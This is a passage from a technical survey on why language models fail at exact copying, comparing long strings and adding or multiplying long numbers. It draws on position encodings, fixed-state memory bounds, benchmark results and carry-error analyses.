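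This method does not depend on the string's content, so repetition does not cause errors. The number of heads grows very slowly with the string's length. The first eight primes multiply to 9,699,690, which gives enough distinct combinations for a string of several million tokens. Guo and colleagues proved that two layers and very low numerical precision suffice.

They also checked whether training finds this solution. They trained the two-layer model and several six-layer models with standard encodings on strings of up to 2,000 letters, many of them repetitive, and required the end marker to be right as well. Near the upper end of the training range, the mean results over three training runs were:

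| Model | Random letters | Long runs | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, 6 layers | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi, 6 layers | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| No position encoding, 6 layers | 75.0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Prime-period rotation, 2 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ALiBi is an encoding that lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. Rotary encoding's results on a single repeated letter varied widely between training runs, so the 25.7% figure is rough.

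On strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, all longer than any in training, the prime-period model averaged at least 98% for each kind of string. At 5,008 letters it fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on strings of runs. The drop is strong evidence that the model uses the clocks, since at that length two source positions show the same combination. On strings of one repeated letter, the three training runs scored 73%, 91% and 3% at 5,008 letters. The model can confuse two letters in these strings without making an error, but not a letter and the end marker. The encoding has been tested only on copying so far, and Guo and colleagues leave open how it would affect ordinary language modeling.

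Changing the text, not just the model, can help. Kraus and colleagues attach a unique label, called a *signpost token*, to each item so that lookup by content can't confuse two places, but longer texts need more labels. The labels add tokens to each step instead of making it smaller, because copying one token can't be split into smaller parts. The same difficulty affects any task that has to line up two long strings, including checking whether they are equal.

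### Models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer can search its whole context because it stores vectors for every earlier token. *State-space models* such as Mamba, like older recurrent networks, read the text token by token and update a state of fixed size, which has to hold everything they will need later. They use less compute on long texts, but the state's fixed size puts a hard limit on how much they can copy exactly.

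The limit follows from counting the model's possible states. After the model has read the source, its state alone determines what it will write. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values, so the model can produce at most 2^b different copies. There are D^L strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, so the model can correctly copy at most a 2^b/D^L share of random strings. For each bit the state is short, the best possible accuracy halves. Jelassi and colleagues, who proved the bound, give the example of a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, which can hold just over 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

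Their experiments from 2024 show that models fell short of this limit. They trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformer needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, didn't learn the task. In a second experiment, the training strings had at most 50 tokens. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer than that, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually with length. A large state could have held many of these strings, so the models failed partly because of what they had learned. Pretrained Mamba models were also worse than transformers of similar size at finding a number in a phone book given in the prompt, even though they predicted ordinary text better.

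Which strings are hard to copy depends on whether a model uses a fixed state or attention. Random text is the hardest case for a fixed state because it can't be compressed, but it is easy for induction heads. A run of 3,000 identical letters is hard for induction heads, but a fixed state could store it as one letter and a count.

Several recent models combine the two. Qwen3.5, which produced the empty answers described above, has three fixed-state layers for every attention layer. Jamba alternates the two kinds of layer, and Falcon-H1 runs them side by side. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hybrid model reads a text, then answers a question about it with only one of its two memories in place, either the stored attention vectors or the recurrent state, and the other reset. The researchers conclude that the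 model cannot retrieve particular items from the recurrent state. If so, hybrid models depend on their attention layers to copy a string exactly.

The state can still help attention find the right place. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives a construction in which a Mamba layer keeps a running value as it reads. The attention layers use that value as a search key, find the latest token that matches it and return the token that follows. In copying, a running count of tokens could likewise supply the index needed for lookup by position. Evidence on trained hybrids comes mostly from small models. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) used models with 430 million and 1.3 billion parameters and noted that earlier studies had used similar sizes.

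### A length threshold for transformers

A counting argument also applies to transformers. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, start from the fact that a model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors differ by less than its numerical precision ε. If each vector has d numbers and a length of at most r, a prompt of m vectors can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ sequences of length n. Some sequences must therefore be out of reach once

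n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Beyond a threshold length, the share of sequences that the model can produce shrinks exponentially. This threshold grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

The researchers tested this with a method called cramming. They froze a model and searched for up to five prompt vectors that would make it write a chosen text exactly. The vectors didn't have to correspond to words. Success stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply, and this length grew almost linearly with the number of prompt vectors. The formula overestimated the growth by a factor of 8 to 20, depending on the model. A refined version, which accounted for the vectors the models actually use, reduced the factor to between 5 and 11.

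Meyer and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% and then collapsed at a length that varied by model. They take this as a sign of a second limit that applies regardless of prompt length.

That reading doesn't fit the numbers. When a model copies, its prompt is as long as its output, so the first formula rules out very little. Even if each number in a vector of 1,000 could hold only one bit, one prompt vector could specify a sequence of about 60 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The second limit relies on a stronger assumption about precision, and its threshold grows exponentially with d. If the base were only 2, a model with vectors of 1,000 numbers would reach the threshold at around 10^300 tokens. Meyer and colleagues left a numerical test of this limit to future work. A collapse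 soon after the training length looks much more like the rotary models' failure in the earlier experiments, where the model had learned to find its place only at the lengths it was trained on.

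## Comparing two long strings

A chain of thought often depends on whether two pieces of text are the same. After copying an equation to a new line, a model may check the copy against the original. In a maze, it has to detect when it has returned to a position it already tried. To find duplicates in a list, it has to check whether each number has already appeared. The answer is one word, "same" or "different", so models often try to give it in one forward pass.

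### A one-token verdict

Suppose a model must compare two strings of n tokens in one forward pass. For each token of the second string, it must look up the token at the same position in the first and check whether they match. It must then combine the n results into one answer that is correct even if only one pair differs.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, construct a two-layer transformer that checks whether two strings are equal. In the first layer, each token of the second string attends to the corresponding token of the first, and the feedforward network writes 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. In the second layer, the last position averages these values and outputs "different" if the average is above zero.

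If one of 1,000 results is a mismatch, the average is 0.001. A trained network can easily lose a signal this small. In bfloat16, 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1, so the signal disappears if the model adds it to an entry that already holds 1. Matches may also leave a small residue instead of an exact zero. If this residue averages 0 in one text and 0.002 in another, two equal strings in the second text can score higher than two different strings in the first.

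Attention can avoid this by giving mismatches higher scores than matches. If the gap between the scores is Δ, a single mismatch among n results gets a share e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1) of the attention. For 1,000 results, a gap of 6.9 gives it half the attention, and a gap of 9.1 gives it 90%. For a million results, a gap of 13.8 gives it half. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length.

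But sharper attention also amplifies false mismatches. If one lookup in a thousand returns the wrong token, and the wrong token always looks like a mismatch, the model will find at least one false mismatch in 63% of equal pairs of length 1,000 and call those pairs different. Each lookup therefore has to be far more reliable than the final verdict needs to be.

### Equality in the BAPO model

In the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), the model of bandwidth introduced earlier, checking whether two strings of known length are equal takes only one bit of summary and one token of attention. If the cut falls inside the second string, the prefix oracle uses its bit to indicate whether the part of that string before the cut matches the corresponding part of the first. For each remaining pair of corresponding tokens, the attention function lets the prefix token through only if the two differ.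 The strings are different if any token arrives or the bit indicates a mismatch. If the cut falls inside the first string, the attention function compares the pairs that the cut separates, and the suffix oracle checks the rest.

Three assumptions make this easier than real comparison:

- *Perfect alignment.* The attention function receives exact positions. The two-layer construction has the same advantage, because the vector of each token in the second string already contains the position of its counterpart. A trained model has to work out how far back to look.
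- *Exact attention.* Only tokens that matter get through, whereas real attention gives every token some weight. Bhattamishra and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, until rounding makes the weight on the right token exactly 1.
- *Unlimited precision.* The oracles compute exactly. The two-layer construction needs more bits per number as the strings grow, while a real model's number format is fixed.

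Alignment probably accounts for most of the gap. Doubling the length of the strings increases the required score gap by only 0.7, but a model that learned to attend 1,000 tokens back then attends to the wrong position, as in the copying experiments.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, arguing that transformers can compare distant strings only through lossy summaries. Two parties who each hold an n-bit string must exchange about n bits to be certain that the strings are equal. Yuan and colleagues add that in a transformer, information about the first string must travel through hundreds or thousands of filler tokens, which dilute it.

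This holds for one-layer transformers but not for deeper ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the size of a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the strings. Attention reads an earlier token directly, so the filler doesn't have to carry information forward. Each token of the second string also does its own lookup, so the total capacity grows with the length of the strings. Filler can still cause errors by adding tokens that compete for attention or by making the distance longer than those seen in training. Yuan and colleagues cite Bhattamishra's paper as evidence of such failures, but the transformers in that paper did almost perfectly on equality.

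### String equality in small trained models

Those experiments compared transformers with LSTMs and two state-space models, DSS and Mamba. The models had to decide whether the two halves of an input of up to 400 tokens were equal.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers made the unequal pairs. When the second half was a fresh random string of zeros and ones, transformers, DSS and Mamba did almost perfectly, while LSTMs struggled beyond a length of 100. But two random binary strings differ in about half their positions, so a model that remembers only the first ten symbols misses about one unequal pair in a thousand. When the halves differed in exactly one token, all the models were nearly perfect, but a model can also solve that task by counting how often each symbol occurs, because a single change always alters the counts.

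To rule out shortcuts, Bhattamishra and colleagues also had the models predict each token of the second half, which amounts to copying. With vectors of 64 numbers, DSS and Mamba did little better than chance beyond a length of 400, while transformers of the same width were almost perfect. Wider DSS models worked at lengths up to 800.

So small transformers can learn to compare strings of the lengths they train on, but their near-perfect scores on the yes-or-no tasks don't prove that they align the two halves. The tests also included no strings longer than those in training.

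### Has this value appeared before?

To find out whether a number has already appeared, a model compares one short string with many earlier ones. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task called Two Sum. The model receives a list of numbers and must return the positions of two that add up to a target. The standard method is to go through the list, subtract each number from the target and check whether the result has already appeared.

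QwQ, an open reasoning model from 2025, got worse in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length and failed completely at 1,000 numbers. In its chains of thought, 98% of the equations were correct, so arithmetic was not the main problem. An error at one number also doesn't affect the others, so only the subtraction for the right pair has to be correct.

Ding and colleagues found two kinds of error. On short lists, QwQ usually found the right pair but gave wrong positions. In one case it skipped entry 75 and labeled entry 76's value as entry 75, which shifted all later labels by one. On longer lists, it more often missed the pair. With a target of 1,973, it reached entry 382, −29,780, and correctly worked out that it needed 31,753. It then wrote that this number was not present, although it was entry 156.

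The model could split each "not present" check into smaller steps by comparing the number with the earlier entries one by one. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that takes up to 499,500 comparisons, so in practice the model has to rely on attention to make many of them in parallel.

A search has the same problem when it returns to an earlier state. In another task, QwQ had to trace a word through neighboring letters in a grid. It tried an average of only 4.9 different paths and repeated some of them several times. At one point it wrote that it would take a different route, then took one it had already tried. It wrote the same path sometimes as a chain of arrows and sometimes as a numbered list, so the tokens around a repeated state differ. Writing every state in one fixed form would make lookup by content easier.

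A model may recognize a path and still repeat it because it has no better idea, so not every repetition is a failure of comparison. When Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 inspect QwQ's failed attempts across the whole benchmark, it found lookup errors in 71% and too little exploration or pointless repetition in 89%. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also did worse on tasks with more steps, but those scores depend on all the skills the tasks require, not only lookup.

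### Finding a difference in a long text

A model can't tell where two texts differ from an overall impression of them. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The score, F1, combines the share of reported lines that were missing with the share of missing lines that the model reported. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on code changes.

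Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. Three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems with inserted lines and at least 86% on code. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention can find an added line, but a missing line leaves no position to attend to. When they put a marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%. The marker also keeps the lines after each gap aligned with the original, so either effect could explain the improvement.

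A model can attend only to earlier text, so the order of the two texts may matter too. If the original comes first, the model can flag a line added in the copy as it reads it, by looking back and finding no counterpart. It can't do the same for a line missing from the copy, because it reads that line in the original before it has seen the copy. On poems, Claude's score fell from 79% to 66% when the question came after both texts instead of before them, but on code it barely changed.

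Models scored lower on documents with fewer missing lines. Fu and colleagues think scattered gaps interrupt the model more often than long ones. The scoring method may explain part of the effect, because the same number of false reports lowers the score more when few lines are missing. Reasoning raised scores by only about 8% on average, and the chains of thought were nearly three times as long as the document. Fu and colleagues suspect the models were copying out the document to find the gaps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

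Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested newer models on near misses. They hid five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random words and asked for them. They then added eight decoys, each a sorted run of five with one neighboring pair swapped. With high reasoning effort and at most 16,000 output tokens, the models found the right run this often:

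| Model | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys next to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The last column shows that the models can spot a swapped pair once they know where to look. Most failures came from running out of tokens. The list is about 128,000 tokens long, so a model that wrote it out would need eight times its budget. When GPT-5.4 could write 128,000 tokens, it reached 92% on the list without decoys. More tokens also helped on the list with decoys, but accuracy stayed well below that on the list without them.

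False alarms are just as important, and a test needs identical pairs to measure them. *DiffSpot* (2026) includes 500 such pairs among its 4,400 pairs of web page images. The model GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a change in 24% of the identical pairs. Seven of the 13 models scored below 30% overall, though aligning two images is a different problem from aligning two strings.

### Comparing in chunks

A chain of thought can replace the single verdict with many small ones. It quotes k tokens of the first string, then the matching k tokens of the second, writes "same" or "different", and moves on. If the separators and the verdict take c tokens per chunk, the whole comparison takes 2n + c·n/k tokens. For two strings of 1,000 tokens and c = 5:

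| Tokens per chunk | Verdicts | Tokens written | Average if one token in the chunk differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,005 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,050 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1 |

The quotations take 2,000 tokens whatever the chunk size, so going from 100 tokens per chunk to 10 adds only 450 tokens. The smaller chunks make a mismatch much easier to detect. They also make the strings easier to align, because each token's counterpart is always the same short distance back, however long the strings are. The chain can stop at the first verdict of "different". If the strings are equal, all 100 verdicts have to be right, which happens about 90% of the time if each is right 99.9% of the time.

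But the model can miscopy the text it quotes, especially in repetitive strings like those that Guo and colleagues tested. At one error per thousand tokens, 86% of comparisons of this length would contain at least one copying error. Many of these errors are harmless, because an error usually makes two equal chunks look different, and the model can quote them again.

An error that hides a real difference is worse. Suppose the model is quoting the second string and reaches the token where the strings differ. The preceding tokens now match the first string, its quotation and the second string. In the first two, the next token is the first string's. If the model looks up the next token by content and picks one of those two, it writes the wrong token, the quotations match, and it answers "same".

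Very small chunks make this lookup harder, because with one token per chunk, the tokens just before the current one are the other string's token, a separator and a verdict. Chunks of around ten tokens avoid this and keep each verdict easy, though the best size for a given model has to be found by testing.

A program can cut the strings into chunks without copying errors, but it could just as easily check whether the strings are identical. Chunks are more useful when the wording may differ. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an industry standard, each about 150 pages long. A model given the whole task in a single prompt missed many changes, so they went through the new version section by section. For each section, a model listed the numbers of the matching old sections and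 a program fetched their text, so the model didn't have to copy it.

Cheng and colleagues measured only how well the models found the matching sections. Working by section was much better than using one large prompt, but the combined answers of three open models included only 79% of the matches. The model never compares the sections it fails to match, so alignment limits chunked comparison too.

Splitting one verdict into smaller ones can also help a model check whether a text is complete. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge that gave one overall verdict approved a clinical note with a fact missing. Checking the facts one at a time identified the missing one, and a physician who reviewed the note blind agreed.

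## Adding long numbers

To add two numbers column by column, a model has to find the two digits in matching places, add them and include any carry. The search for matching digits is the same as in copying and comparing, and the arithmetic is trivial. The difficulty of a step depends mainly on which end of the answer the model writes first.

### Starting from the left or from the right

4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one input can change every digit of the answer. Models normally write the leading digit first, so the forward pass that writes it has to determine whether a carry starts in the units column and travels through all the others. A model that starts with the units needs only two digits and one carry for each digit it writes.

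How a column handles a carry depends on the sum of its two digits. If the sum is 10 or more, the column sends a carry to the left. If it is 8 or less, it never does. If it is exactly 9, the column passes on whatever it receives. Whether a carry reaches a column therefore depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not sum to 9. A model can check all columns in parallel, so a long run of columns that sum to 9 does not need many layers. But the forward pass has to find the column where the run ends, which can be any distance away.

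When the two digits in a column sum to 9, the column carries only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 9, so this happens in one column out of ten, and in both of two adjacent columns one time in a hundred. Tests on random numbers therefore contain few long runs of such columns.

A model that writes the units first doesn't have to write down the carries. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, explains that the model can tell whether the previous column sent a carry from that column's two digits and its answer digit. The two digits are enough unless they sum to 9, in which case an answer digit of 0 means that the column sent a carry and a 9 means that it did not. Each step therefore reads the same small number of tokens, however long the numbers are.

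A chain of thought can also add from left to right if it revises its result. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a late carry changes the digits already written. For 4999 + 5001, the running results would be 9, 99, 999 and 10000. The last step still changes every digit, but by then the carry is known, and the model only has to check that the digits before it are nines.

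### Looking one column ahead

Some smaller models don't search for the end of the run. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write one digit per token. It used simple classifiers to try to read the later digits of a three-digit sum from the models' internal vectors while the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers could partly recover the tens digit, but their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer.

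The team concluded that the models look one column ahead and guess the carry when that column's digits sum to 9. To test this, they wrote five sets of 100 problems with different carry patterns. The models had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9, with problems such as 246 + 155, where the ones carry into the tens, and 256 + 142, where they don't.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured. But they treated all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A tenth of random digit pairs sum to 9, and the rule has to guess in those cases, so it should be right only about 95% of the time. Mistral scored close to that, 94.6%, without a worked example. Gemma scored 97.1%, so if it erred only when the digits summed to 9, it guessed wrong in about three of every ten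 such cases, compared with five for the rule.

The same rule fails more often when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, a carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and the next column's sum does not determine the carry in 9 of 37 possible cases. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of addends rose from two to eleven.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a similar window in a one-layer transformer trained on five-digit addition. Each attention head covered three adjacent digits of each number, too few to follow a carry through a long run of columns that sum to 9. The model learned the units digit first and chained carries last. With four heads, it got all 10,000 new random sums right, but this was a weak test of long runs because fewer than 4% of random five-digit problems have even two neighboring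 columns that both sum to 9.

Long runs of carries can be easy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The models got 97% to 100% right when a carry ran through every column, but only 66% to 74% on problems with digit patterns that suggest carries but form no long run. The long-carry problems may be familiar to the models, because 9999 + 1 was the only four-digit test problem that Dalton found in the public data from the model's later training.

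### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested how well larger models add long numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers and asked for each sum, telling the models to write only the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all released in 2024 or 2025, and also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to execute code. A response counted as correct if any number in it was the right sum.

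Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually computed the sum in a short program and did far better. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

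The paper calls the models "frontier reasoning models" but gives no reasoning setting and doesn't report whether they could reason in hidden text before they answered. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did reason first, their scores measure what a model achieves when it chooses its own steps, not what it can do in one forward pass per digit.

Two kinds of error explain most of the wrong answers:

- *Misaligned operands.* The model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted. For 555555 + 123456, the right answer is 679011. A model that shifts the second number one place to the right computes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum, with shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 tries.
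- *Close carries.* The first wrong digit is too large by one although the column to its right, including any carry into it, came to 9, or too small by one although that column came to 10. The model has carried when it just missed the threshold, or failed to carry when it just reached it.

Misalignments and close carries together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's were mostly close carries, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, sometimes thousands of digits long, as in the copying tests.

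In random sums, about a fifth of the columns are close carries. In about half of these, the two digits sum to 9, which a one-column lookahead cannot settle. In the other half, the digits sum to 8 and a carry arrives, or they sum to 10 and no carry arrives. Looking one column ahead is enough for this second half, so a short lookahead explains only part of these errors.

### How tokens group the digits

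The size of the misalignments suggests that they come from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left and leaves the last one or two digits as a shorter group. For example, 8234567 becomes 823, 456 and 7. GPT-4o and apparently Claude Opus 4.1 use a similar scheme, and their most common misalignment was three places, or one token. The Gemini and Gemma models seem to have one token per digit, and they were typically off by one place, which is also one token.

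Grouping from the left also makes the place value of a group depend on the length of the number. Take 8234567 + 5111111 = 13345678:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 823 | 456 | 7 |
| Second number | 511 | 111 | 1 |
| Sum | 133 | 456 | 78 |

The sum has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its first token covers different columns from the tokens above it. The model can't get that token just by adding 823 and 511, because the result, 1334, has four digits and the token holds three. The model also has to produce all three digits in a single pass, so the tokenizer sets a minimum step size.

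GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that no short group was left over. Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in those of the other models. However, the models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall. Larger groups of digits mean fewer tokens to line up, though mixing group sizes may cancel some of this benefit.

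Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 added long numbers more accurately when separators forced it to group the digits from the right, as in 8,234,567. The groups in both numbers and their sum then line up by place value.

### Do errors accumulate independently?

Bie and colleagues propose a simple account of carry errors, in which the model writes from left to right and errs only at close carries, with probability p each time, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is the product rule with close carries as the steps. A sum of 100-digit numbers has about 20 close carries, so an error rate of 3.4% at each would cut accuracy to one half.

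To check this, they picked problems with 15 close carries, which were typically about 75 digits long. They set p to match each model's overall error rate and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what a constant p predicts, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. The test leaves out misalignments, which a constant error rate describes badly because one shift makes the digits after it wrong too.

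It also holds the number of close carries fixed, so it can't show whether p grows with the length of the problem. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length, with tools switched off and ten problems in each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of the sums right at 344 digits, Claude 4 Sonnet at 244, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79 and Grok 4 at 73. They ruled out a constant error rate per step for all 19 combinations of model and task, including these four. Accuracy stayed high for longer than a constant rate allows and then fell faster.

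Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions influence each other. But their curves would look the same if errors occurred independently within each sum, at a rate that rose with the sum's length. This explanation would also reconcile their curves with the Google result. Each lookup in the copying experiments also became less reliable in longer texts.

If the error rate rises with length, a model should do better when it works on shorter pieces in separate calls. Hou and colleagues tested this on multiplying strings of quantum operators, another task done position by position. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time at about 80 positions in one call, 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the gain when it put the pieces back together. Hou and colleagues have not yet run the test on addition, where carries would also have to pass between pieces.

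Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a rising error rate from the way attention works. Each step of an addition needs only a few tokens, but attention gives some weight to irrelevant ones as well. These small errors add up over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. The same imperfect weights are at work in every step, so the errors are correlated. For a task of length c, the accuracy is the probability that

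X₁² + … + X_q² < q / (r·c²),

where the X's are independent standard normal random numbers. The parameter r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the result. The formula also extends to values of q that are not whole numbers. For q = 2, the accuracy is 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)).

The table compares this curve, for q = 2 and r = 0.004, with a constant error rate per digit that gives the same accuracy at ten digits. These values of q and r are close to those that Raju and Netrapalli fitted to addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

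| Digits | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.8% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| 40 | 71.0% | 14.5% |
| 80 | 50.4% | 3.8% |

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning switched on. It fitted well almost everywhere but failed completely for decimal addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt gave a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted Pro's results. It also fitted Pro's binary addition without a special prompt.

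The good fit is weak evidence that the noise is correlated. If the contributions of different tokens were uncorrelated, c² in the formula would become c, and that version fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer c² because it gives small values of q that they can interpret as a number of plausible wrong directions. But for Pro's digit-by-digit addition, q is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions. The data do support a per-step error rate that rises with length.

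All three models did worse on binary numbers than on decimal ones. Carry runs may be part of the reason, because a binary column passes on an incoming carry whenever its two bits differ. That happens in half of all binary columns, compared with a tenth of decimal columns.

### Formats that make the step smaller

Researchers were reformatting sums before today's reasoning models existed. Bie and colleagues' survey covers attempts from 2021 to add hints or restructure the problem. By 2023, Nayoung Lee and colleagues had found that small transformers learned arithmetic better, and from fewer examples, when the training data showed detailed intermediate steps, often called a *scratchpad*.

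The procedure that Raju and Netrapalli imposed is a scratchpad for current models. Their example is 123 + 4567:

1. Write each number as a list of digits: [1,2,3] and [4,5,6,7].
2. Reverse both lists: [3,2,1] and [7,6,5,4].
3. Pair the digits, with zeros where a number has run out: (3,7), (2,6), (1,5), (0,4).
4. Add each pair: 10, 8, 6, 4.
5. Go through the sums from left to right, keep the last digit of each and carry the rest: 0, 9, 6, 4.
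6. Reverse the result: 4, 6, 9, 0.
7. Join the digits: 4690.

Writing the numbers as lists gives every digit its own token, reversing the lists puts the units first, and pairing the digits means the model aligns the operands only once. No single forward pass has to align digits, add them and resolve carries. On the fitted curves, the length at which the model gets half of the sums right rises from about 20 digits to 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from about 19 to 36 for DeepSeek R1. But the model has to write ten numbers per column instead of one, and most of them are copies, which it can get wrong.

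The plain-addition figure for Flash is far below the 79 digits that Hou and colleagues measured for the same model, but the two studies used different prompts and different numbers of problems per prompt. Each length applies to a model in a particular setup, so only comparisons within one study show how a format affects it.

Index labels directly address digit alignment, much like the signpost tokens that Kraus and colleagues use. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash label the digit in place k with xᵏ, as if the number were a polynomial. They tried this only on multiplication, where Flash with the labels outperformed Pro with a plain prompt.

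A smaller step helps only if the model can perform it in the new format. Dalton asked Olmo-3 to write its answers units first, which should make every carry easy. The model's final version got 56.9% right, compared with 85.9% in the usual order, and its earliest version dropped from 81.6% to 22.7%. Separating the digits of the operands with vertical bars lowered the final version's accuracy to 56.3%. The formats were tested on different problems, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their small transformer on reversed answers. Its accuracy at multiplying a long number by a single digit, which also involves carries, rose from 90.1% to 100%.

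Olmo-3 did benefit from working in its own format. When Dalton asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a bare answer, the final version's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 93.1%. These figures cover only the 291 of 384 problems on which it finished both responses within 2,048 tokens. Only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems met this condition, because the model often failed to stop reasoning. The changes at the two earlier training stages were not statistically significant, and one was a decrease.

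Dalton also tested whether the model uses the carries it writes. On 51 four-digit problems, Dalton blocked attention to the line that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", while the model continued its reasoning. The digit in that column changed about as often as when Dalton blocked a random line. The line before the one applying the carry usually also states the carry, so the model could still read it there. When Dalton blocked both lines, the digit changed significantly more often than with a random pair of lines. Other digits changed too, so the missing carry may not be the only cause.

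## Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so it has all the difficulties of adding long numbers, with more to add. Each digit in the sum of two numbers depends on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, while a middle digit in the product of two four-digit numbers depends on three or four products of digits and a carry that can reach 35.

### What one answer digit needs

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. The digit in place i of one number times the digit in place j of the other belongs to column i + j. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe each column with one quantity, the *running sum*, which is the sum of the column's digit products plus the carry from the column to its right. Its last digit is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 983 × 43:

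| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×3 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tens | 8×3 + 3×4 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 9×3 + 8×4 = 59 | 3 | 62 | 2 |
| Thousands | 9×4 = 36 | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| Ten thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

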